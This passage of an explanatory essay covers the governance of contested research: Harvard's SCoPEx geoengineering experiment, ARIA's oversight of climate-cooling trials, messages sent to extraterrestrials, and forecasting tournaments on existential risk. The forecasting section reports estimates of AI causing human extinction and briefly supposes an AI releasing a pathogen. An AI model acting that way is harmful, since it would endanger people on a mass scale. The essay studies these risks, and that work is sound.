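An engineer or a lawyer can usually finish the first three, but engagement has no obvious end, because somebody has to decide whom to ask, how many must agree, and what happens if they refuse.

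### The flight from Kiruna

The team planned to test the balloon and its equipment over Kiruna, in Arctic Sweden, in June 2021. The flight would have released nothing. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, and several environmental groups wrote to object. According to Dialogue Earth's *Who should govern solar geoengineering?*, Swedish groups, including Saami organizations, wrote a letter warning of "risks of catastrophic consequences" from spraying the stratosphere.

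On March 31 the committee advised Harvard to suspend all equipment flights in Sweden until it could make a recommendation based on public engagement there. The researchers accepted this advice, and the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that would have launched the balloon, canceled the flight.

The council's refusal to meet the researchers then created a problem for the planned engagement that more time could not solve. Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* (2021) reports an interview in which the council's vice president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, acknowledged that the first test carried limited risks but opposed testing solar geoengineering anywhere. The council had refused because a meeting would look like a negotiation, as if adjustments could make the tests acceptable.

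Her reasoning makes sense, because a group that joins a process designed to improve a project may find that others treat its attendance as consent. But the committee could only recommend changes to the experiment, such as a different launch site, a smaller flight or a longer consultation, and none of these answered an objection to the whole technology.

The committee added members from Japan and South Africa later that year and continued writing its framework. The team considered a launch in the United States, but in August 2023 it told the committee that it had suspended work. Shaw and Stock confirmed this on behalf of Harvard in *An Update on SCoPEx*. On March 18, 2024, the committee published its final report and Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment, which had released no particles in the ten years since it was first proposed. He told Scientific American, in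 *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, that it was time to focus on other research in the field.

### What the members learned

Bedsworth's main complaint is that the committee started too late. The researchers had made the early choices, and to outsiders the committee looked like an afterthought or a way to justify a project that Harvard had already decided to support. Shuchi Talati, also a co-chair, adds in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* (2024) that Harvard had intended the committee for an experiment within the United States. She considers the committee partly a success because later projects can use its framework, though she admits that the team did not use all of it.

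The members and the researchers also struggled over who should lead engagement. If the researchers lead it, people may suspect them of trying to sell the experiment, and physicists and chemists are rarely trained in engagement. If the committee leads it, the committee becomes part of the project it is supposed to judge. The final report recommended that future teams start as early as possible, include social scientists, avoid assuming what communities will worry about, and plan how to respond to what they hear. Sikina Jinnah, another co-chair, told UC Santa Cruz that she and some colleagues would have needed more work on engagement before they could recommend going ahead.

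Some researchers took a different lesson. Bedsworth quotes one of the lead investigators as saying that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". She fears that others will agree and do their experiments quietly. If they do, the committee will have made the field less transparent, although its members wanted to make it more so.

Most of this account comes from the committee's members, who have an interest in seeing the framework as valuable. But their criticisms are believable because several reflect badly on their own work.

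### The case for treating small trials like other science

SilverLining, a nonprofit that supports research into cooling the climate, told the committee it was asking the wrong questions. In its *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment*, it argued that a small experiment needs a check for direct physical harm and an independent scientific review. It said that governments should address larger questions about the technology, and that public opinion should influence decisions about funding and deployment, not a particular study.

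The Legal Planet article on "trolling" goes further, arguing that opponents of all solar geoengineering use calls for engagement to delay experiments they could not defeat openly. It says there is no clear reason to give Swedes a special say, since the flight put them in no more danger than anyone else. The people with the most to gain from the research live mainly in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and nobody consulted them about the delay.

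The article is right that delay also harms people. But it ranks Sweden among the countries least vulnerable to climate change, and a national average is a poor guide to how vulnerable reindeer herders in the Arctic are. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study of the Saami intervention, counts Indigenous peoples among those most vulnerable both to climate change and to any environmental effects of geoengineering.

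International rules have not settled the matter. In 2010 the countries in the UN biodiversity convention adopted a decision that some campaigners read as a ban on geoengineering. Andy Parker, who runs a charity that supports research on the subject in developing countries, said in Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking critics say* (2024) that the decision restricts only activities with significant effects on biodiversity across borders, which leaves room for small trials. He added that it is not legally binding.

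### Alameda

Two weeks after SCoPEx ended, a trial with almost no special governance became public. Researchers led by the University of Washington, with support from SilverLining, were spraying tiny particles of sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier docked in Alameda, California. They were testing whether their sprayer made particles of the right size and how the particles spread over the water. In marine cloud brightening, ships would spray such particles into low clouds to make them reflect more sunlight.

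The researchers planned to use less than 100 tons of salt a year, while the oceans release billions of tons into the air. They made sure they were complying with the law, but told the public about the experiment only after it had begun. City officials and residents had not known its full scope. The city council paused the work and voted in June to stop it, even though independent studies had found no harm to health or the environment.

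Alameda is good evidence that safety and legal compliance are not enough in practice. A trial also needs the cooperation of whoever controls the site, who may react badly to learning about it from a newspaper. Alameda is weaker evidence that a committee would have saved the trial, because SCoPEx had one and people in Sweden still heard about the flight late enough to feel ignored.

### ARIA's second attempt

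The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is now trying to avoid both mistakes. It is spending £56.8 million on 22 projects on cooling the climate. It set up an independent oversight committee in late 2024, before it announced the research teams in spring 2025. The committee includes Talati and Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist who studied SPICE. Matthew Watson, who canceled the SPICE flight, leads one of the projects, which sends drones through volcanic plumes.

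ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes five outdoor experiments.

| Experiment | What it involves | Place and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Thickening sea ice | Pumping seawater onto ice in winter, over at most 1 square kilometer | Northern Canada, since January 2026 |
| Brightening clouds | Bursts of seawater spray lasting 5–10 minutes | UK, not before 2028 |
| Brightening clouds | Similar seawater spray | Great Barrier Reef, continuing earlier work |
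| Charging fog | Electrodes on drones, over an area like a football field | UK, winter 2027 if approved |
| Aging mineral dusts | Milligrams in a container on a glider; nothing released | UK or elsewhere, no date |

ARIA requires that any effects fade within 24 hours or be fully reversible. None of the five experiments releases particles into the stratosphere, so ARIA has avoided the kind of trial that caused the most trouble. SCoPEx may not have met the rule, since its plume would have thinned out quickly but some of the dust could have stayed up for months.

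ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* requires teams to consult local communities and publish independent environmental and legal assessments before the committee examines their plans. ARIA's chief executive makes the decision, publishes the committee's advice alongside his reply, and explains any disagreement. Committee members may criticize the decision in public.

The ice experiment went through this procedure first. In December 2025 ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval. It quoted the missions of the organizations involved, one of which wanted to "prove and scale" its methods, while another hoped for large projects within five to ten years. Because the work might lead to something much larger, the committee also wanted ARIA itself to make its best effort to obtain consent from the bodies that represent Inuit across Canada and the Arctic, as well as from the local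 communities. It suggested that ARIA could consider a delay if that consent did not arrive in time.

Nine days later the chief executive, Ilan Gur, replied in ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025). He approved the funding, provided an independent assessment confirmed that the teams had followed the law. He was satisfied that the two communities near the sites had given free, prior and informed consent. With the larger Inuit bodies, the aim would be to build consent "over time", and his staff were to do their best to consult them before work began.

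A Canadian law firm found that the project had all the permits it needed, and pumping started in January. One of the project's leaders told Mongabay that by the end of May the treated ice was 50 centimeters thicker than the surrounding ice (*In the Canadian Arctic an experiment aims to stabilize thinning sea ice*, 2026).

This procedure worked better than Harvard's. The committee existed from the start and said who should lead each part of the engagement, and readers can compare its advice with the decision to see where Gur asked for less. But the ice project was a fairly easy case, because one of the teams had already worked with its community for several seasons. In April 2026, *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) reported that three of the five experiments were still looking for sites. A proposal to spray seawater off a British coast will be a harder test of the procedure.

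### Companies and state bans

ARIA's rules cover only the projects it funds. In 2022 an American company, Make Sunsets, released balloons filled with sulfur dioxide in Baja California. It stopped working in Mexico after the Mexican government said it would prohibit geoengineering, then launched balloons in the United States. Also in 2022, a small group in Britain, without ARIA funding, tested a balloon meant to carry sulfur to high altitude, despite serious concerns among scientists.

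Stardust Solutions has much more money. Talati reports that it raised $60 million to develop a particle that it intends to patent and sell to governments. As of December 2025, it had published no peer-reviewed research and had no outside oversight. SPICE ended partly because of a possible financial stake in deployment, which is how Stardust plans to make money.

Some American states have instead banned solar geoengineering outright. In 2024 Tennessee prohibited the release of substances intended to change the weather, the temperature or the amount of sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Florida's law allows up to five years in prison. Some supporters of these laws believe the debunked theory that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. The bans make no exception for releases as small as a few kilograms of chalk, so a SCoPEx committee would have had no decision to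 make in these states.

In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day meeting in Reykjavik on intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more open about its aims but remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that governments and companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage, and that the rules are not keeping up.

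### Whether the committee failed

Harvard's committee was slow, and some of its problems were avoidable. Harvard could have appointed it in 2014 instead of 2019, and somebody could have spoken to the Saami before choosing Kiruna. The engagement that the committee had called for never took place in the three years between the halted flight and the final report.

Fixing all of this might have saved the equipment test, but probably not the experiment. The committee could judge whether the balloon was safe, legal and scientifically useful, and whether anyone stood to profit. But the experiment's strongest opponents were asking whether anyone should develop solar geoengineering at all. Twelve or so unpaid advisers to one university had no authority to answer that, and there was no government body they could refer it to. Approving the experiment would have looked like permission for the whole field,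 while rejecting it would have meant stopping a harmless measurement because of objections to the field.

The members reached a similar conclusion in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), which argues that standardized or centralized rules, set in advance, could reduce these tensions. *Time for a Government Advisory Committee on Geoengineering Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes a standing advisory body for the United States. A national body could decide whether the country should fund such research and how large trials may be. A committee for one experiment could then check whether the experiment stayed within those limits.

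Agreement between countries will be harder. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day exercises in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other groups in a crisis over stratospheric particles. The players did not agree on a set of rules in any of the exercises. Those representing states exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. Role-playing is limited evidence about real governments, but it suggests that negotiators should decide early how large a trial can be before it counts as deployment.

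## When any one group can act alone: messages to extraterrestrials

A team that wants to spray particles into the stratosphere needs a launch site for its balloon, and a government can forbid the flight. Sending a message to another star takes only a few minutes on a large radio dish and the operator's consent. Several teams have sent such messages since 1974. Astronomers have drafted declarations and resigned from committees over them, but there has never been a binding procedure for anyone who wants to transmit.

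### Arecibo and the Astronomer Royal

On November 16, 1974, the American astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message in ones and zeros toward Messier 13, a group of stars about 25,000 light-years away (Rosa-Aquino, 2024). About four people had written it, and sending it took 168 seconds. A reply would take 50,000 years to arrive, so nobody expected a conversation. But Drake told his audience, in a speech replayed in Scientific American's *Reflecting on the Arecibo Message*, that with this transmitter "the Earth is exceedingly visible".

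Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote to Drake that sending a message was very hazardous, because any creatures out there might be "malevolent - or hungry". He had worried about this before. *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013) recounts how Ryle's group at Cambridge picked up regular radio pulses and for about three weeks seriously considered whether another civilization had sent them. Ryle suggested, half joking, that they burn the records, because people who heard the news would want to signal back. The pulses turned out to come from a neutron star.

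Drake replied that it was too late to hide, since television, military radar and spacecraft commands revealed Earth's presence every day. daviddarling.info's *opposition to CETI* quotes his letter and repeats the common story that Ryle asked the International Astronomical Union to condemn such messages. Penny reports that neither Ryle's archive nor the union's contains such a request. But in 1976 another British astronomer, Bernard Lovell, wrote privately to the union on behalf of "a number of distinguished individuals", asking whether it should alert the world's governments. The union consulted Drake, whose message had started the argument, and decided no action was needed.

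### Rules for replying

The first agreed rules covered replies to a detected signal, rather than messages sent without one. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics, a nongovernmental society of space specialists, adopted a voluntary *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. Under its eighth principle, nobody should reply until "appropriate international consultations" had taken place, and a separate agreement would set out how to hold them.

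The International Academy of Astronautics' 1995 *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* went further, proposing consultations on whether to send any message at all. These would take place in the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space and elsewhere, be open to every interested state, and aim for consensus. The academy presented both documents to the UN committee in 2000, but the 1995 declaration remained a draft.

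Meanwhile, people kept transmitting. Two scientists, Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, designed a set of symbols that they hoped aliens could decode. They contacted Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian astronomer who worked with a large dish at Evpatoria in Crimea, and he agreed to oversee the transmission (Centauri Dreams, *Freelancing an Interstellar Message*, 2016). Zaitsev's team sent several messages from 1999 onward.

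In 2008 the senders of another message let users of the social network Bebo vote on its contents, but not on whether to send it. About half a million of the site's 12 million users took part, according to Hatfield and Trueblood's *SETI and Democracy*.

### The resignations

Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who had led the work on the 1989 declaration, also led the work on the second one. His draft called for international consultation before any deliberate transmission, whether or not anyone had detected a signal. Brin, in *Shouting At the Cosmos*, describes this as a modest request that people in charge of radio telescopes discuss their plans openly before making Earth much more visible. Brin, an astronomer and novelist who had helped draft the first declaration, accuses several members of the academy's committee of abruptly changing their minds and dismissing their critics as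 paranoid. One was the chairman, Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute in California. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which involves only listening.)

According to Universe Today's *Who Speaks for Earth?*, Shostak saw no clear criteria for regulating transmissions. He denied Brin's charge that the institute was protecting people such as Zaitsev.

The committee met in Valencia, Spain, in October 2006 and deleted the call for consultation before first messages. Michaud and John Billingham, who had led NASA's search for signals, resigned, and Brin also withdrew. Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* (2017) dates the two men's decision to resign to the Valencia meeting, while Centauri Dreams' *Active SETI and the Public* (2007) puts Michaud's resignation in September 2007. Most of the detail about the quarrel comes from the people who left, so Brin's claim that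 the meetings were stage-managed deserves some caution, but the change to the text is not in doubt. The critics said they opposed only messages sent without consultation.

### A statement, then a transmission

In February 2015, critics released a statement at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. They said that a worldwide "scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" had to take place before anyone sent a message. Elon Musk signed the statement. That July, Douglas Vakoch, a psychologist who had worked on message design at the SETI Institute, founded METI International to study and send messages.

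In October 2017 his organization and a Barcelona music festival used a radar antenna near Tromsø, Norway, to send short pieces of music and a mathematics lesson to Luyten's star, about 12 light-years away. They announced it the following month. They sent more in 2018. MPR News' *calling the cosmos* (2017) had reported that Vakoch planned to begin a continuing series that year. In 2022 a group led by Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a design for another message, *A Beacon in the Galaxy*, and suggested telescopes in China and California that could send it. The group does not appear to have sent it.

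### What the 2026 declaration covers

The academy streamlined its declaration in 2010 and began a fuller revision in 2022. The International Academy of Astronautics' revised *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated June 1, covers replies only. Under Principle 7, people who search for signals should cooperate with international consultations on whether to answer a confirmed detection and what to say. The consultations should take place through the UN and other broadly representative bodies, and "no reply should be sent" until they finish. A footnote excludes messages sent before anyone has detected a signal, as a "separate and distinct subject". METI International could therefore repeat its 2017 transmission without breaching the declaration.

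The declaration has no legal force. Its lead author, Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee, told Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that he had no doubt the committee would advise against replying. But the academy has still not set out how the international consultations would work. It left that to a separate agreement in 1989 and again in 2026.

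The academy's own consultation was fairly small. According to its press release (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026), the update "involved more than 350" researchers and practitioners. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited more than 350 people to comment in August 2025 and received 30 responses on the main form. Over 70 percent of those who rated the draft gave it at least 8 out of 10. The drafters were still discussing the reply clause late in the process. They strengthened it in 2024, then offered milder alternatives the next summer before settling on the present wording. They also decided not to ask anyone to sign the declaration, because they saw it as the whole field's responsibility, so no observatory has individually promised to follow it.

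### Whether Earth is already visible

Drake's answer to Ryle is still the main argument for transmitting. Vakoch told Nautilus that any civilization slightly more advanced than ours could pick up the 1950s American television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Shostak estimated in 2010 that an antenna the size of Chicago could detect Earth's stray signals from a few hundred light-years away. Brin replies that television and even military radar fade into the background noise within a few light-years.

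Much of this disagreement is about the size of the receiver. A signal weakens with the square of the distance, so an antenna with 100 times the area can detect it 10 times as far away. Chicago covers about 600 square kilometers. If an antenna that size can detect Earth at 300 light-years, an antenna of 1 square kilometer, which is larger than any on Earth, can detect it at about 12 light-years.

A directed beam is far brighter. Arecibo's dish focused about 450,000 watts so tightly that anyone inside the beam would receive as strong a signal as from a 20-trillion-watt transmitter broadcasting in all directions. A powerful television station broadcasts at about a million watts. The beam is therefore 20 million times brighter, and the same receiver could notice it about

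√20,000,000 ≈ 4,500

times farther away. But the beam covered only about one part in 40 million of the sky and lasted less than three minutes, while Earth's stray signals go out in many directions all the time.

Reading a message is harder than noticing a signal. Billingham and a co-author calculated in 2010 that aliens with 1 square kilometer of antennas could read a message sent from Evpatoria in 1999 from no more than 19 light-years away. The targets of the Evpatoria messages were 45 to 70 light-years away, according to Centauri Dreams, so aliens there would need roughly 6 to 14 square kilometers of antennas. Aliens with an antenna the size of Chicago could read the message from more than 450 light-years away.

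Brin asks what the senders hope to achieve if Earth is already conspicuous. Vakoch answers that a deliberate message would show that humans want to talk, which television broadcasts do not. Cooper (2017) considers the opposite possibility, that nobody is likely to hear the recent messages. In that case, there may still be time to seek agreement before someone sends a stronger one.

These numbers also help explain why Shostak found it hard to see where a rule would begin. Astronomers who track asteroids by radar use similarly powerful beams, and most of the energy misses the asteroid and goes on into space. A rule could exempt that work, but the beams would be just as easy to detect.

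### Danger, and the cost of silence

Both sides generally expect that any civilization able to hear us would be older and more capable. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, in a galaxy more than 10 billion years old, so we are very unlikely to meet a civilization newer to radio than we are. Critics point out that when technologically stronger societies met weaker ones on Earth, the result was often slavery or colonial rule. John Gertz, a former chair of the SETI Institute's trustees, told Nautilus that if aliens were hostile, their ability to harm us could be "absolute".

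Drake thought that warlike societies would destroy themselves before they learned to cross interstellar space. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that alien carnivores would probably find our amino acids unpalatable, and could make food at home with a fraction of the energy the trip would take. These are reasonable answers to Ryle's fear of hungry aliens, but they do not rule out other motives, and a single exception to Drake's rule could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sagan himself opposed transmitting, according to Brin, and thought that newcomers to the cosmos should listen for a long time first.

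If every civilization listens and none transmits, nobody will ever hear anything. Contact might bring scientific knowledge that humans would not otherwise gain for centuries. Vakoch suggests that others may be watching Earth and waiting for a sign of interest, an idea known as the zoo hypothesis. Brin instead suggests that if wise and generous aliens are keeping quiet, perhaps they know something we don't. Nobody has evidence for either idea. Waiting a few years for discussion would make little difference when a reply would take decades at best, but a ban with no end date would give up whatever contact might offer.

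### Why no experiment will settle it soon

In 2016 the journal *Nature Physics* published a warning by the physicist Mark Buchanan, *Searching for trouble?*, and Vakoch's response, *In defence of METI*. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, cites their exchange as a sign of how unsettled the question is. He writes the value of sending a message as

*U* = *pM* − *C*,

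where *p* is the chance that someone detects it, *M* is the average value to humanity of whatever they do next, and *C* is the cost of transmitting. The dispute is mostly about whether *M* is positive or negative.

Suppose the chance of detection is one in a million, and a civilization that detects the message has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The message then carries

0.000001 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 expected deaths.

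If the same civilization also had a 2-in-1,000 chance of telling us something that saved 8 billion lives, the message would save 8 lives on balance. Nobody has any basis for choosing between these numbers.

Haqq-Misra describes three policies, each of which starts from an assumption about *M*:

- **Precautionary malevolence** assumes that contact would do net harm, so nobody should transmit until the search for signals succeeds.
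- **Assumed benevolence** assumes that it would do net good, so people should start transmitting when the likely benefits justify the cost.
- **Preliminary neutrality** sets *M* at zero. Anyone may transmit at their own expense until somebody detects a civilization, and then all transmissions stop for a worldwide discussion.

He argues that a moratorium cannot be justified as a way to gain time for research, because only the discovery of another civilization could settle the matter. He supports this with a proof based on the halting problem, a question in computing that no single program can answer correctly in every case. The proof does not work because it shows only that a solution to the halting problem could be used to answer the question about aliens, which is also true of many easy questions. It would have to show that an answer about aliens could be used to solve the halting problem.

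His practical point is stronger than the proof. None of the messages described here has reached its target. The one to Luyten's star should arrive in about 2030, and the earliest possible reply would reach Earth in about 2042. If none comes, it could mean that nobody lives there, nobody was listening, or someone heard the message and chose not to answer. Research could still help people choose a policy without proving anyone right. For instance, a survey that found no sign of life on nearby planets would lower *p* for those targets, which would reduce both the hopes and the fears about contacting them.

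Preliminary neutrality has a more serious problem. It leaves the decision to whoever is most eager to transmit.

### The unilateralist's curse

If transmitting is a mistake, somebody may still do it even when nearly everyone who considers it can see that it is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyzed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several well-meaning groups can each do something that affects everyone, and each estimates the consequences with some error. The group with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to act, so the action happens more often than it should, even if the groups' estimates are right on average.

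If each of *n* groups independently misjudges with probability *p*, the chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 20 groups that have access to a powerful dish, and a 5 percent chance that each wrongly decides to transmit, this gives

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64 percent.

With 50 groups it is 92 percent. The same arithmetic applies to private geoengineering releases.

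Under Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's principle of conformity, each group should be less willing to act alone than its own judgment suggests, by enough to offset the added risk from having many groups that could act. In the example, each group would have to cut its chance of wrongly transmitting from 5 percent to about 0.26 percent to bring the chance that at least one does so back to 5 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe three ways to do this.

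The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they still disagree, or cannot talk, a group can treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting. Suppose three groups are each right 95 percent of the time, and transmitting is initially as likely to be wise as unwise. If two have considered it and declined, a third that favors transmitting has only a 5 percent chance of being right. Restraint is weaker evidence in METI, because most observatories have probably stayed silent for lack of money or interest rather than because they judged transmitting unwise.

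The remaining remedy is to defer to a rule or an institution, such as a vote, even against one's own judgment. The table shows what would happen if several of the 20 groups had to agree before any could transmit, assuming that each group also has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a message worth sending.

| Groups that must agree | Chance that a harmful message goes out | Chance that a good message is blocked |
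|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 percent | Almost zero |
| 2 | 26 percent | Almost zero |
| 3 | 8 percent | Almost zero |
| 11 (a majority) | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 90 million |
| All 20 | Almost zero | 64 percent |

Supporters of METI can fairly object that deference may favor silence, since one overcautious group can block a good message if every group has to agree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg apply their principle to groups that can block an action as well as to those that can take it. Requiring only two or three groups to agree avoids most of this problem.

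The very small numbers in the table assume that the groups make mistakes independently. If the groups all believe that aliens already know about us, they may all be wrong, and a vote would then give little protection. A rule also restrains only the groups that follow it. If 15 of the 20 groups comply and 5 do not, the chance of a harmful message is still 23 percent, or more if those 5 are the careless ones. Finally, the model assumes good intentions, but Hatfield and Trueblood point out that a few past messages were advertisements.

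### Who could decide for everyone

The UN has the widest membership, and the 1995 draft would have given the UN's space committee a central role. But if states had to reach consensus, one government could block a message, as in the last row of the table. Vakoch thinks international consultation is a nice idea but almost impossible to enforce, and sees little chance of agreement on what to say. Hatfield and Trueblood add that governments at the UN differ enormously in how democratic they are.

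The International Academy of Astronautics has the expertise and an existing declaration, but it cannot make anyone comply. Garrett himself doubts that scientists are better placed than anyone else to decide what should happen after a detection.

Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, has suggested a meeting modeled on the biologists' 1975 conference at Asilomar. The field is small enough for such a meeting, and its members could start with a short pause in sending messages. But unlike the biologists, they would have little new evidence to wait for and would have to discuss questions of value.

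Hatfield and Trueblood asked the public. In September 2019 a polling company put two questions for them to about 2,000 British adults. The first asked how humanity should decide on its response to an unambiguous message from aliens:

| Preferred way to decide | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A team of scientists | 39 percent |
| Elected representatives | 15 percent |
| A worldwide referendum | 11 percent |
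| A citizens' assembly of randomly chosen adults | 11 percent |
| Don't know | 23 percent |

In a referendum on whether to reply, 56 percent of respondents would vote to make contact and 13 percent against. These answers come from one country and concern replies, so they do not show whether people would approve of a first message to aliens who may not know we exist. The public's preferences may also conflict, because respondents preferred that scientists decide, and Garrett expects his committee to advise against the contact that most respondents favored.

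Hatfield and Trueblood recommend a team of scientists nominated by different regions of the world, informed by polls and citizens' assemblies, with a role for elected politicians who specialize in science. This mixture is sensible, but nobody has the authority to set it up. They also examined the COVID-19 pandemic as a possible parallel to contact, and found that politicians largely led the response, with almost no direct public involvement in decisions about lockdowns. Politicians might take charge in the same way after a real signal, whatever astronomers had agreed beforehand.

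Rules on first messages may be easiest to apply to the people who run the transmitters. In an article that Centauri Dreams discussed in 2007, the astronomer David Grinspoon observed that governments and large organizations controlled most of the suitable equipment, but he expected it to spread to small groups and individuals. Until it does, observatories could refuse to send any deliberate message unless a second institution had reviewed and approved the plan. In the example with 20 groups, that condition alone would cut the chance of a harmful message from 64 to 26 percent. Observatories in several countries would have to adopt this rule together, because a team that one of them turns away can ask another.

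## Having opposed experts forecast and argue together

In the disputes over colliders and bird flu, opponents published rival calculations and replied to each other in journals. They seldom worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds, and nobody measured whether their estimates were getting closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, has tried to do both for threats to humanity. It has people who disagree estimate probabilities for the same questions, argue with each other, and then estimate again. Participants argue only for what they believe, unlike an appointed red team.

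### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote up its results on biological threats with the institute, says 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists took part. The superforecasters had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, which mostly covered political and economic events less than two years away. The specialists included AI researchers, people who work on pathogens, and generalists who study threats to humanity.

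In the first of four stages, participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, argued, and wrote a joint document with the best case for the team's median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the points still in dispute. They could revise their own forecasts along the way.

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For forecasts beyond 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say and scored higher the closer they came. The organizers paid bonuses to people who did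 this well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives median forecasts for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
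| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

For each of the first three causes, the specialists are the people who work on that threat. The AI specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 12 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the specialists' median for a catastrophe from any cause as 20 percent.

The figures for pathogens are the weakest. The organizers feared that a discussion might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about pathogens only in surveys, and just seven specialists in biological risk answered the last survey. Their estimate was about 80 times higher than the superforecasters' estimate. Yet the two groups roughly agreed about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and biological weapons. Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their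 overall estimates with these routes, or that the specialists had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI means about 30 million expected deaths, and the specialists' 3 percent means 240 million. Even the lower figure is about 250,000 times the 120 expected deaths that Kent calculated for the Brookhaven collider, though it covers everything anyone might do with AI until 2100 rather than a single machine.

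### Why few minds changed

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the original hope was that the two groups would combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and converge on good predictions.

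The format may have been part of the problem. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In comments under the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting his own reasoning by the time it came. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. Critics also suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too many other questions to answer.

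The two groups did agree on which risk should get the most additional money and research time. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks.

### A smaller group with more time

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with 22 people and only one subject, AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents agree on what evidence would count and look for it together.

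The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent and explained their reasons well. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to put the chance above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended the first candidates, and the organizers then searched more widely.

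For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views before looking for questions that might settle the disagreement. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
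|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
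| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk, not to the arguments they had heard. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs. One doubled his forecast only because most people's were higher.

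Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because in a final survey members of each group described the other side's best arguments much as that side did. The skeptics thought that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that arguments without real examples deserve little weight. The concerned participants thought that survival also required many things to go right, and pointed out that less intelligent species often died out when more intelligent ones, such as humans, arrived.

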